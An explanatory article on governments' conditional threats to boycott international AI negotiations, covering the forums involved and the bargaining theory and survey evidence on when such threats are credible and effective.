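# Threats to boycott international negotiations on AI: how they work and when they are believable

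## What is a conditional boycott threat, and which AI negotiations could face one?

A conditional boycott threat is a government's statement that it will not attend a negotiation, will walk out of it or will not sign its result unless the other parties meet a named demand. A recent example appeared on 30 August 2026, when Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, published a post attacking the American AI company Anthropic. According to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), its writers also said there could be no "substantive" talks between the two governments until Washington had shown that American AI firms answer to the same rules on safety, disclosure and auditing. Officials from the two countries expected to hold AI talks within weeks, before President Xi Jinping's state visit to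 Washington.

### The four parts of a threat

A complete threat has four parts: who is making it, what they demand, what they will do if refused, and the deadline. Governments often leave one out.

The speaker matters because only some people can commit a government. A government can disown a newspaper columnist's boycott threat more easily than one its president makes in public. Yuyuan Tantian falls between the two. Bloomberg describes it as an account that frequently signals official policy thinking, so foreign diplomats have reason to read it closely. But Beijing could have let the terms lapse without any minister having to retract a statement.

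The others must be able to meet the demand and to tell when they have met it. The August demand does poorly by this standard because, as Bloomberg reported it, it did not specify what would count as proof or who would judge. A vague demand lets the threatener declare itself satisfied whenever it likes, but it also makes it harder for the others to end the threat by complying.

The act is whatever the threatener would withhold. In August that was "substantive" discussion, which is less than a boycott. Chinese officials could have attended and only read out prepared statements without contradicting the post's wording.

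A deadline sets when the other parties must decide. Bloomberg reported no deadline, but Xi's visit, which was to begin in the last week of September, served as something close to one. Summits often serve as deadlines because a host who has invited forty heads of state cannot easily change the date.

A government that threatens to stay away unless the host changes the agenda is also promising to attend if the agenda changes. This promise is called an assurance, and a threat is of little use without it. A host who expects a boycott anyway, or a second demand as soon as the first is met, has no reason to concede.

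### Moves that look similar

An unconditional boycott means staying away without making a demand. The United States skipped the leaders' part of the 2025 summit of APEC, the forum of Pacific-rim economies, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. This was a mild case, and Washington had made no demand that the other leaders could have met to secure American attendance. The US boycott of the 2025 G20 summit is harder to classify because it came with a complaint about the host country.

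A government gives a warning when it tells the others what it would do anyway, for its own reasons. Bloomberg reported that in July 2026 Chinese officials were still asking for clarity on the agenda of the AI talks, partly so that they could decide whom to send. A statement such as "Whom we send depends on what we will be discussing" is a warning if it is true, but a threat if the speaker would have sent the minister regardless and hopes to get the agenda changed. Outsiders often cannot tell which it is, and this helps a government that is making a threat, because people readily believe a government that says it will act in its own interest.

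A government must attend a meeting to veto a decision. On 25 February 2022, for example, Russia's ambassador attended the UN Security Council and vetoed a draft resolution deploring the invasion of Ukraine. Refusing to sign is the closest case to a boycott. It differs from a veto because the other governments can usually publish a declaration without the missing signature, whereas a veto leaves them with no decision. The difference is smaller in bodies that work by consensus, where any member who objects can hold up the rest.

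Withdrawal ends a state's membership of a body. The United States, for example, left UNESCO, the UN's culture and education agency, at the end of 2018 and rejoined in 2023. A member that withdraws gives up its vote and its duties, usually after a notice period, whereas a member that boycotts a session can attend the next one. Governments can also make withdrawal conditional ("we will leave unless..."). Withdrawal is the most severe action a boycott threat can include, although many AI forums have no membership to give up.

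A threat to exclude is the reverse of a boycott threat, because the insiders tell another party that it will lose its place. The United States would be making one if it told a partner in its technology supply-chain group that it would lose its seat if it joined a Chinese-led AI organisation. A boycott can also exclude a country if enough members take part. In March 2014 the other seven members of the G8 announced that they would not attend the summit Russia was to host in Sochi, and would stay out of the group until Russia changed course. This was formally a conditional boycott, but it excluded Russia in practice because the seven went on meeting as the G7.

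### What governments demand and what they withhold

Some demands concern who attends, under what name and with what rank. In these participation disputes, small differences of form can matter a great deal. Taiwan, for instance, endorsed the principles of Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group, through a separate joint statement, according to Tanner and colleagues, and is not listed among the signatories of the main declaration. A government that cared about Taiwan's status could refuse to attend unless the organisers adopted such an arrangement, or unless they rejected it.

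Other demands concern what the parties will discuss. The August post called for all participants to jointly draw a line between "genuine security threats and mere technological competition". Whoever draws that line decides which American worries about Chinese AI belong on the agenda.

A third kind of demand is about the text, sometimes a single word. After Xi and President Donald Trump met in September 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry used the term "AI" when it announced the results. The White House used "SI", for "super intelligence", which Trump prefers, and stated that the leaders had agreed on that wording, according to *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an AFP report in The Straits Times. Neither side had to give way because each could publish its own statement. A joint declaration has only one text, so a government that cares enough about the word can refuse to sign.

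Finally, a government can ask for a concession on another subject. The standard example in AI is "chips for safety", in which the United States would ease its export controls on advanced AI chips and China would commit to stronger safety measures. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, has published an argument that such a deal deserves rejection in 2026, as it did in 2024. The negotiators may also have no power to grant such demands, because officials who evaluate AI models do not issue export licences.

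The August demand is probably closest to a concession on another subject, though it does not fit any of these neatly. It concerns AI safety, as the talks do, but meeting it would require action in American domestic regulation.

The acts that a government can threaten run from mild to severe:

| Act | What the government withholds | How it can go back |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a junior delegation | Rank, and the authority to decide | Send a minister next time |
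| Attending without substantive talks | Real negotiation | Start negotiating |
| Attending without signing | Its name on the text | Sign later, if the text stays open |
| Walking out partway | The rest of the meeting | Return to the room |
| Missing a whole meeting | Its presence and its voice | Attend the next meeting |
| Staying away until the others concede | All further meetings | Declare the demand met, or back down |
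| Leaving for good | Its place in the process | Ask to rejoin |

The first three are partial boycotts, in which the government still takes part at a lower level. The order reflects how much a government withdraws and how hard it is to come back, not how much it harms the others. A large state that attends a summit but refuses to sign may harm the host more than one that stays away.

The mildest acts, such as sending lower-ranking officials, are the hardest to recognise. At the UN's AI meeting in Geneva in July 2026, the United States took part at working level, with a senior adviser from the White House science office delivering its remarks, and the European Commission sent a director-general. An observer can infer very little from a delegation's rank alone, since ministers also miss meetings because they are busy or not much interested. Rank becomes part of a boycott threat only when someone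 has tied it to a demand.

### Credible and effective

A threat is credible if the other parties expect the threatener to carry it out if they refuse the demand. Credibility is separate from effectiveness, which means leading the other parties to concede something they would otherwise have kept.

A boycott threat can be credible but ineffective, or effective even when few people believe it. Suppose a small country announces that it will skip the next AI summit unless the host adds a session on the water that data centres use. Even if everyone believes the threat, the host may leave the programme alone because the country is dispensable, meaning that the others can reach a worthwhile agreement without it. Now suppose a major AI power threatens to walk out over one sentence in the declaration, and the host thinks there is an 80% chance that it is bluffing. A cautious host still changes the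 sentence, because a walkout would wreck the summit and the sentence is worth little. The threatener's outside option, which is what it could get by acting alone or joining another group, affects both the credibility and the effectiveness of its threat.

It is harder to establish that a threat was effective than that it was believed. Other governments' statements and preparations, such as a fallback text or a second venue, give evidence of what they believed. But judging effectiveness requires knowing what governments would have done without the threat, which nobody can observe. A host who adds a session after a threat may have already planned to add it, so a concession that follows a threat is weak evidence that the threat caused it.

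### The AI forums

The forums below differ in what a government could withhold from them, and in how well the others could manage without it.

- The AI summits are large meetings of leaders, ministers, companies and researchers, with a different host each time. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in 2023, and Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed. The fifth will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), and the United Arab Emirates will host the one after that in 2028, Swissinfo (2026) reported. A government can withhold its leader's presence or its signature on the closing declaration, and not much else.

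- The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings all 193 member states together with companies, academics and civil society. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027, the only further session in its current mandate, Tanner and colleagues report. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 members, informs the Dialogue with an annual report; its co-chairs declined to make policy recommendations in the first one.

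- The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, produced the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The treaty, its Framework Convention on AI, had 21 signatories in June 2026, by the count of the Council of Europe (2026) itself. The United States and ten other non-member countries took part in the negotiations, and the convention enters into force once five signatories, at least three of them Council members, have ratified it, as BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* explains. With a threshold that low, no single government can stop the treaty by refusing to sign. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*.

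- Governments discuss military AI in several places. The main ones are the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM, which began in The Hague in 2023, and the UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, which work by consensus. Trump and Xi also dealt with the subject directly in November 2026, when they agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, as US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

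- The US–China AI Dialogue is a bilateral channel on the risks and benefits of AI. The two sides held its first round in September 2026 inside their trade talks, China's commerce ministry announced in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), and they also agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led that round and the governments set the next for 27 November, the Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported. With only two parties, neither is dispensable: if one stays away there is no meeting.

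- The World AI Cooperation Organization is a body that Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025, with a tentative headquarters in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it in July 2026, Tanner and colleagues report.

- Pax Silica is an American-led group, dating from December 2025, that aims to secure the supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Its declaration is nonbinding and had 24 signatories after a summit in Washington in June 2026. A government that walks out of a wider forum might turn to Pax Silica or to the Shanghai organisation instead, depending on which of the two would have it.

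## How does a threat to stay away change a bargain?

Suppose a host is planning a summit and wants another government to attend. The guest dislikes the agenda and says it will stay away unless the host changes it. Each side scores every possible result, with higher scores being better, and the host's score comes first in each pair below. If the guest attends on the host's terms, the result is (9, 3). If the host meets the demand and the guest attends, the result is (5, 6). Meeting the demand therefore lowers the host's score by 4 and raises the guest's by 3. Each government's scores measure only its own preferences, so the host's 9 and the guest's 3 are not comparable.

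### Four possible boycotts

What the threat achieves depends on what each side would get if the host refused and the guest stayed away.

| Result of a boycott (host, guest) | Would the guest carry it out? | Would a host that believed the threat concede? | The threat is |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | Yes, 4 beats 3 | Yes, 5 beats 2 | Credible and effective |
| (6, 4) | Yes, 4 beats 3 | No, 6 beats 5 | Credible but ineffective |
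| (2, 2) | No, 3 beats 2 | Yes, 5 beats 2 | Effective only if believed |
| (6, 2) | No, 3 beats 2 | No, 6 beats 5 | Neither |

Suppose a boycott would be worth 2 to the host and 4 to the guest, perhaps because the guest is a major power that could hold its own summit. The host would lose most of the value of its event if the guest stayed away, so it changes the agenda. If the boycott would instead be worth 6 to the host and 4 to the guest, the guest would still rather stay away than attend on the host's terms, but the host can run a decent summit without it. The host refuses to change the agenda, and the guest stays away.

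Suppose a boycott would hurt both sides, leaving the host and the guest with payoffs of 2 each. A host that knows the guest's payoffs refuses its demands, and the guest attends anyway, because attending brings it 3 and staying away only 2. A host that wrongly believed the threat would give in. If a boycott would instead leave the host with 6 and the guest with 2, the threat achieves nothing, because the guest has no good alternative to attending and the host would lose little from its absence.

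These answers come from reasoning backwards from the guest's choice after a refusal. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, apply the same test to any final offer. The other side can dismiss the offer as bombast unless the threatener would gain by carrying out the threat after a refusal. The guest might escape this test by committing itself in advance, but Binmore (1988) argues in *Social Contract II* that announcing a commitment is not enough, because a real commitment needs something to enforce it.

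A boycott threat is credible when the guest would rather stay away than attend on the host's terms. If the host believes the threat, it is effective when the host would rather meet the demand than go without the guest. The first condition depends only on the guest's payoffs and the second only on the host's, so either can hold without the other. The guest's assurance that it will attend if the host meets the demand must also be credible. A guest that would get 7 from a boycott and 6 from attending after a concession would stay away even if the host conceded.

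### When the host is unsure

Hosts rarely know a guest's numbers. Let p be the probability, in the host's eyes, that the guest will stay away if refused, and suppose that a boycott would leave the host with 2. Conceding gives the host 5 for certain. Refusing gives it 2 with probability p and 9 with probability 1 − p. The host therefore concedes when

5 ≥ 2p + 9(1 − p),

which means that p must be at least 4/7, or about 57%. The 4 is what the concession costs the host (9 − 5), and the 7 is the damage a boycott would do (9 − 2). A host that cares only about its average result gives way when the probability of a boycott is at least the cost of conceding divided by the damage.

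A smaller demand can succeed even if the host is much less convinced that the guest will stay away. If the guest wants only one sentence changed, and the change would leave the host with 8, the threshold falls to 1/7, or about 14%, so even a threat that is probably a bluff can work. But if a boycott would leave the host with 6, the threshold for the original demand is 4/3. Since no probability can exceed 1, making the threat more believable would not help.

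The guest can make the same calculation. If it guesses that the host puts the chance of a boycott at one half, it can hope for a concession that means a loss of up to 3.5 for the host. Its full demand would mean a loss of 4 and would fail, but a smaller demand that meant a loss of 3 would succeed. A government that doubts its threat will be believed therefore has good reason to ask for less than it wants.

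### Compromise and the disagreement point

So far the host could only accept the whole demand or reject it. Now suppose it can also meet part of the demand, and that meeting half gives (7, 4.5), compared with (6, 4) for a boycott. Both governments prefer meeting half to a boycott, so they can bargain over how much of the demand the host will meet.

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) gives the best-known answer. It describes a negotiation by the deals open to two people and by what each gets if they do not cooperate, which economists call the disagreement point. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) gives the example of a country negotiating over its tariffs while seeking to join the European Union. If the talks fail, the old tariff stays and the country does not join. A deal needs both sides' consent, but a boycott threat relies on either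 side's power to bring about the disagreement point alone.

Nash then listed properties that a reasonable settlement should have:

- No other deal would make both sides better off.
- Two bargainers in identical positions get the same.
- Changing the scale on which someone measures their preferences does not change the deal.
- If some deals that the two would not have chosen become unavailable, their choice stays the same.

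Only one rule satisfies all four. It selects the deal that gives the largest product when the two sides' gains over the disagreement point are multiplied together. In the summit example, suppose the two can settle anywhere on the straight line between (9, 3) and (5, 6). With the boycott at (6, 4) as the disagreement point, the rule gives a deal of about (6.8, 4.6), in which the host meets a little over half of the demand. A guest whose threat failed to win the full demand can therefore still win part of it, if the guest is willing to take less.

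When the parties are dividing money and value each dollar equally, the rule gives them equal gains. Suppose they have 100 to divide, and if they fail to agree, one gets 30 and the other gets nothing. Under the rule, each gets their fallback plus half of the remaining 70, so they end with 65 and 35. People call this "splitting the difference".

A party can therefore gain by damaging itself, if it damages the other side more. Lowering its own fallback by 10 and the other's by 30 would raise its share by 10. Nash explored this in 1953 with a game in which both players first choose what they will do if the talks fail and then bargain. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein stress that the result holds only if the players are committed to carrying out those threats. A boycott that would hurt the guest a little and the host a lot looks powerful under this rule, but the guest still has to explain why it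 would accept even a small loss.

Fear of failure also affects the terms, and a government that dreads a failed summit should expect a worse deal. In one version of the accession example, Kıbrıs assumes that both sides are indifferent to risk, and Nash's rule sets the tariff halfway between the Union's ideal and the candidate's. When he makes the candidate more averse to risk, the tariff falls to a third of the way from the Union's ideal.

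### Bargaining by alternating offers

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) models the haggling that Nash's rule leaves out. One player proposes a division, and the other accepts or refuses. In the standard version, a player who refuses makes the next proposal, and so on without limit. The players are driven to agree because waiting leaves them worse off.

Suppose two equally patient players are dividing a sum that shrinks by 10% after every refusal, and whoever proposes keeps a share x. A responder who refuses makes the next proposal and can keep a share x of a sum that is 10% smaller, or 0.9x. The responder will therefore accept any offer of at least 0.9x. The proposer offers exactly that and keeps the rest, so 1 − x = 0.9x and x is about 53%. As the time between offers shrinks, the advantage of going first disappears and the split approaches 50–50.

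In this model, the more patient side gets the larger share. If delay reduces the host's value twice as fast as the guest's, the guest gets about two thirds. A host with a fixed summit date may lose more from delay than a guest that cares little whether the parties agree this year or next.

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, showed that alternating offers lead to Nash's solution when the parties lose very little by waiting. But the analyst has to choose the right disagreement point, and Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein distinguish three ways in which talks can fail. The parties may argue for ever, an outside event may break the talks off, or one party may leave for its best alternative. The disagreement point should reflect what the parties get from endless argument or an accidental breakdown, but not what a party could get by leaving,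 which is its outside option.

### When an outside option matters

Suppose two parties are dividing 100 and would settle on 50 each without threats. If the first left, it could get 30 elsewhere, while the second would get nothing. The first threatens to leave unless it gets more than 50. The second has no reason to agree, because the first would give up 50 for 30 if it left, so the split stays at 50–50.

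If the outside option rises to 60, the party would leave rather than accept 50, so the other side has to offer 60 to keep it. The other side does not have to offer more, since 60 is all the party could get elsewhere. They settle on 60 and 40. Economists call this the outside option principle. An outside option changes the bargain only if it is worth more than its owner would otherwise get by staying, and then the owner gets exactly what the option is worth.

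Splitting the difference instead gives the party 65 when its outside option is worth 30, and 80 when it is worth 60. A diplomat who reasons this way will think that every improvement in a government's alternatives strengthens its bargaining position. Under the outside option principle, joining a rival AI organisation strengthens a government's position only if that organisation offers more than the government would get by staying.

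The distinction matters because governments use "boycott" to mean two different things. A government that skips a summit and makes deals elsewhere is using an outside option. One that suspends talks until the others concede is closer to a union on strike. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein note that in wage bargaining the disagreement point should reflect what each side receives during the strike. If a government could enjoy a benefit worth 30 during the suspension, without leaving for good, that benefit would count toward its disagreement point, and splitting the difference would be the right calculation. The other governments therefore need to consider what a boycotting government would receive while it waits, as well as what it could get by leaving.

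The principle also depends on when each party can leave. In the standard version, a party can walk out only after refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to improve its terms. The economist Avner Shaked instead let a party leave immediately after the other side refused its proposal, as might happen in a quick deal over the telephone. Several outcomes then become possible, including some in which the other side believes a "final offer" and some in which it does not. A host should therefore want the chance to make a last offer before a boycott begins, and a guest that wants its ultimatum believed should want to deny the host that chance.

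### What people do in experiments

In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested the outside option principle against splitting the difference. They gave outside options to pairs of bargainers at random, and a player could take the option only when responding to an offer. The outside option principle performed well in the comparison, since an option tended to affect the deal only when its owner would have done better to leave.

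More than thirty years later, Brekke, Ciccone and colleagues repeated the test with more extreme options in *Reference points in sequential bargaining*. In the sessions on outside options, 136 students in Oslo bargained in pairs over 80 units, which shrank by 10% after each refusal. Each player had an outside option worth either 20 or 60, which some received at random and others earned in a decoding task. If one player left, the other got nothing.

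Responders with an option worth 20, a quarter of the total, averaged 42% to 52% of that total, which is close to an even split. Those with an option worth 60 averaged 70% to 75%. Whether the players had earned their options made no significant difference.

Two results fit the theory less well. Responders walked out in 26% of the games with random options and 41% of the games with earned options, although the proposer could always have made an offer that left both better off. Proposers also gained surprisingly little from a strong option of their own. A proposer with an option worth 60 could have refused any counter-offer below 60 in the next round, so a responder with an option worth 20 should have settled for about 25%. These responders averaged 52% when the options were random and 42% when they were earned. Perhaps players find it hard to reason about an option that the other side can use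 only later.

Other experiments support the theory less well. Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied several conditions at once, including the outside options, the cost of delay and the chance that the game would end. The results largely contradicted the theory's predictions. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and players with one seemed to expect this. Still, behaviour tended to differ more between games where the theory predicted larger differences. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, found that people underuse a strong bargaining position, even when an equal split would give them less than their fallback.

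Experiments with students playing for small sums are weak evidence of how foreign ministries behave, since ministries have more time to calculate and more at stake. The results roughly support the principle that a good alternative strengthens a bargainer and a poor one does little. They are also a reason to expect more walkouts than the theory predicts, since people sometimes leave when both sides would have gained from a deal.

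### More than two parties

When many governments negotiate, the host's loss from a boycott depends on whether the others can make up for the absent government. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein discuss a seller with one item and two possible buyers. Suppose each buyer would pay up to 1. If either threatens to leave, the seller can turn to the other, so competition pushes the price up to 1 and neither buyer gains anything. If one buyer instead values the item at 3 and the other still values it at 1, the first must pay at least 1 to outbid the second. It can therefore gain at most 2, which is the amount its presence adds to the total value of the trade.

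A government's dispensability can be measured by how much less an agreement would be worth to the others without it. If they can produce an agreement worth 95 without that government and 100 with it, they should concede no more than 5 to keep it. A country's size can be a misleading guide. A small country that provides an essential part of the chip supply chain may be harder to replace than a large one that would contribute only a signature.

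Governments that a negotiation could do without individually can become indispensable as a group. If the two buyers agreed to stay away, the seller would have nobody to sell to. But the seller could break up the pair by offering one of them a slightly better price. A group boycott can be broken in the same way, and each member has to worry that another will settle first.

Bargaining theory is less useful for prediction when three or more parties must all agree. In an example from Shaked, three players take turns proposing a division, which both of the others must accept. If the players are patient enough, any division can be the outcome, depending on what they expect of one another. A confident prediction about a boycott in a large consensus negotiation therefore needs evidence from outside the bargaining model, such as precedent or knowledge of the governments involved.

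### How voting rules change the damage

A rule that everyone must agree strengthens a boycott threat because it can make a government indispensable even if the others could easily manage without it. In the summit example, the host's result from a boycott could be 2 under this rule instead of 6, because the remaining governments could no longer adopt anything. Under majority rule, the others can still vote, so they lose only what the absent government would have contributed.

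But the details of the rule matter, because being absent can have a different effect from objecting. The table shows what one state in a body of ten can do.

| Rule | If the state stays away | If it attends and objects |
|---|---|---|
| All ten must sign | It blocks the agreement | It blocks the agreement |
| Consensus among those present | The other nine can adopt the text | It blocks the text |
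| Majority of all ten members | The others need six of their nine votes | The others need six of their nine votes |
| Majority of those present and voting | Five votes are enough | Six votes are enough |

The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law describes consensus as adopting a text without a vote as long as no state openly objects. A state that stays away cannot object, so under this form of consensus it gives up its veto. The Soviet Union lost the use of its veto in a similar way when it boycotted the Security Council in 1950. A state would do better to threaten to attend and block the text. A boycott has the full legal effect of a veto only where the rules count absence as refusal, for instance where a treaty needs the signature of every state that negotiated it. In other cases it may still have political weight, because the other states may see little value in a "consensus" that a major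 power did not join.

Under majority rule, a boycott can give a minority more power than its votes do if the body needs a quorum. Suppose a ten-member body cannot vote unless seven members are present. Four members who oppose a proposal would lose by six to four if they attended, but they can prevent the vote by staying away.

A formal right to block is also more useful to some states than to others. *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) argues that the organisation's practice of deciding by consensus favours the status quo, but that members differ in their ability to keep up a veto. *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2003), a study of the same organisation and its predecessor, the GATT, attributes this difference to powerful states, which apply pressure from outside the rules and so tilt the results in their favour. A small state's objection to an AI text formally counts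 as much as that of the United States, but the small state may soon face pressure over aid or trade and may not be able to sustain its objection for long.

Treaty designers seem to treat the right to block decisions and the right to leave as partial substitutes. A state that can block a bad decision has less need to leave. According to The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, 41% of organisations that decide unanimously have an exit clause, compared with 57% of those that decide by majority with one vote per state.

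A government that stays away also loses its influence on the text. Diplomats who attend can soften a definition, add an exception or trade support with others. Suppose this work would raise the value to the guest of attending on the host's terms from 3 to 4.5. Attending would then be better for the guest than a boycott worth 4, so its threat would no longer be credible. The others might also adopt rules that hurt the absent government, which would lower the value of the boycott below 4. If the others can write the rules without a government, its threat to stay away may therefore be both less effective and less credible.

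A government can sometimes benefit from an agreement it refuses to join. If other governments agree not to deploy a dangerous kind of AI system, for example, it gets some of the added safety without accepting the limits. This makes staying out more valuable to that government, so its threat to boycott is easier to believe.

### What the simple model leaves out

Most summits belong to a series, which can give a guest more reason to carry out a boycott and a host more reason to refuse a demand. If the parties met only once, a guest would not carry out the boycott worth (2, 2), because it would lose 1 by staying away. But if staying away persuaded the host to concede at the next summit, the guest would gain 3 then, so the boycott is worthwhile if the guest puts the chance of success above one in three. When the boycott is worth (2, 4), the host loses 3 today by refusing, but avoids losing 4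 next time if the refusal deters another demand. At the AI summits, though, the host that takes this loss may leave most of the benefit to the next host.

A long dispute can also do damage beyond the meeting that started it. In the model of *Repeated bargaining*, new sums to divide keep arriving, but the parties lose every one that arrives while an old dispute remains unsettled. A quarrel over one summit's agenda would have a similar effect if it also halted the working groups and the incident hotline. During the dispute, the parties may also act against each other in other ways, such as by imposing sanctions or holding a competing meeting. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, let the bargainers' payoffs during a disagreement depend on how they act towards each other, and found that the model can then have several equilibria instead of one.

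Prestige is harder to handle because the threat itself can change it. A host that might have quietly altered its agenda may find it humiliating to do so after a public demand. If that humiliation lowers the value of conceding from 5 to 1, the host will refuse even if a boycott would leave it with only 2. Audience costs may likewise make attending after a failed threat worse for the guest than staying away, and so turn a bluff into a real boycott.

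Finally, governments usually negotiate over several issues at once. In an example from Nash's 1950 paper, Bill and Jack barter goods that they value differently. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, because each values what he receives more than what he gives up. A host that cannot change its agenda may likewise have something else that the guest values more, such as a seat on a working group or the right to hold the next summit. The host learns from the boycott threat how much the guest wants a concession, but the concession that settles the dispute may be one that nobody had demanded.

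## What makes others believe the threat?

In the summit example, a guest that would get 2 from a boycott and 3 from attending on the host's terms can only bluff. But suppose that backing down would also harm the guest, perhaps because its leader promised voters to stay at home and would look weak by attending. If that harm is 1, attending on the host's terms is worth 2, the same as a boycott, and if it is greater, the guest does better to stay away. The threat is therefore credible if the harm is at least 1. The guest avoids this harm if the threat works, because it occurs only when the host refuses and the guest attends anyway.

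### Giving up the choice

Governments can deliberately make it harder for themselves to back down. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by giving up some of its freedom. The usual example is the game of chicken, in which two people drive at each other and whoever swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. Schelling thought democracies were especially well suited to this tactic (Snyder and Borghard, 2011, *The Cost of Empty Threats*).

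A government's simplest way to bind itself is a public pledge. A president who says on television that she will not go to the summit unless the host drops a session will lose some standing if she goes anyway. A government can also send an official with written instructions not to sign any text that lacks a certain sentence, and no authority to change those instructions. The official can then truthfully say that he isn't allowed to compromise, although this is less convincing if he can phone his minister. A parliament can also pass a law limiting what officials can agree to. Since 2011, for example, the US Congress has barred NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China without special clearance. When a NASA official tells Chinese counterparts that he cannot agree to a joint project, they can confirm the restriction by reading the law.

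Devices that commit a guest to its boycott threat work only if the host learns of them before it decides, and if the guest cannot quietly undo them. They must also release the guest once the host concedes. A law that bars ministers from attending a summit, whatever its agenda, gives the host no reason to change the agenda.

The host can bind itself too. Suppose it has told its parliament that the agenda is final, and breaking that promise would lower the value of conceding from 5 to 1. The host would then rather accept a boycott, which is worth 2 to it. If the guest has also made backing down worse for itself than boycotting, the boycott goes ahead and both sides get 2. Before they made their promises, both would have preferred that either the host concede or the guest back down. Binding oneself is therefore safest for the side that does it first and makes sure the other side has noticed.

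### Tying hands and sinking costs

In a 1997 article, *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished between tying hands and sinking costs. A government ties its hands when it arranges to suffer a penalty only if it backs down, as the president does with her televised pledge. It sinks costs when it spends resources in advance that it cannot recover whether or not it backs down. It could do this by mobilising troops or, before a summit, by paying for the hall and speakers of a rival conference.

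Unlike tying hands, sinking costs does not change what the guest will want to do after a refusal. A guest that has spent 1 in advance gets 2 from attending and 1 from a boycott, so it still prefers to attend. The spending can only be evidence that the guest means its threat, and only if a guest that means it would spend more than a bluffer.

In the summit example, spending would not make the threat believable. A bluffer gets 6 instead of 3 if the host believes it, so it would spend up to 3 to be believed. A sincere guest, for whom a boycott is worth 4, gains only 2 from the concession and would spend at most 2. Any sum large enough to deter the bluffer would therefore also deter the sincere guest. Spending works better when the sincere guest also values the concession more than the bluffer does. If the concession were worth 8 to the sincere guest, it would spend up to 4, and it could show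 that it was not bluffing by spending 3.5.

The rival conference may be useful for a different reason. Once the guest has paid for the hall, staying away becomes more attractive. If this raises the value of a boycott above 3, the guest no longer needs a signal, because it has a better outside option.

People may also misread such spending. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) describes an experiment by Quek in which determined players were more likely to pay an extra cost, but those who saw them pay did not find their threats more credible.

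### Audience cost theory

The best-known account of tied hands is Fearon (1994), *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, which models a crisis as a contest of endurance in which each leader can keep raising the stakes, give in or start a war. A leader who gives in suffers political damage for having made an empty threat. This damage, called the audience cost, grows the longer the public confrontation lasts. Leaders who expect to give in therefore want to do so early, so those who hold out reveal that they are serious. A leader who has escalated far enough may also become locked in and fight over something that was not worth a war at the start.

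In a boycott dispute, the guest might lose 0.2 by taking back a ministry spokesman's remark, 0.6 by taking back a statement to parliament, and 1.3 by taking back the leader's own public vow. The threat becomes credible somewhere between the statement to parliament and the leader's vow. A host that wants to avoid facing a credible threat should settle while only the spokesman has spoken.

In Fearon's model, democracies also have an advantage because their voters can remove a leader who bluffs. According to Snyder and Borghard, the model implies that democracies should make fewer limited probes that they are ready to abandon, and prevail more often in crisis bargaining.

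*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence that voters disapprove of leaders who make threats and don't carry them out. Tomz asked a sample of Americans to read about a country that had sent its army to take over a neighbour. Some read that the president stayed out. Others read that the president threatened to push the invaders back by force, then did nothing when the invasion continued. The invader kept its gains in both versions and no American fought, so the only difference was the empty threat. About half of those who read about the threat disapproved of how the president handled the crisis, compared with about a third of those who read that he stayed out, a gap of 16 percentage points.

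Tomz also varied the invader's strength and motives and the American interests at stake, and the penalty appeared across a wide range of these conditions. It was larger when the president had moved troops as well as made a threat. When Tomz asked people why they disapproved, they tended to mention inconsistency, lost credibility and general incompetence, which is consistent with Fearon's theory.

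A 16-point penalty for backing down does not by itself make a threat credible, because a leader compares it with what he would lose by carrying out the threat. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, criticised Tomz for leaving out this comparison, and ran two large survey experiments that measured the president's approval after every possible outcome, including war. If a president would lose 16 points by backing down and 25 by fighting an unpopular war, he backs down. In the summit example, a guest that would lose only 0.5 by giving in still attends.

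Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, argue that people punish leaders who back down both for being inconsistent and for having threatened force at all. They call the second penalty a belligerence cost. The usual experiment compares a leader who bluffed with one who stayed out, which mixes the two penalties together. After separating them in their own experiment, Kertzer and Brutger concluded that the usual design may overestimate how much people care about inconsistency. They also found that the penalty depends a good deal on who the leader's supporters are.

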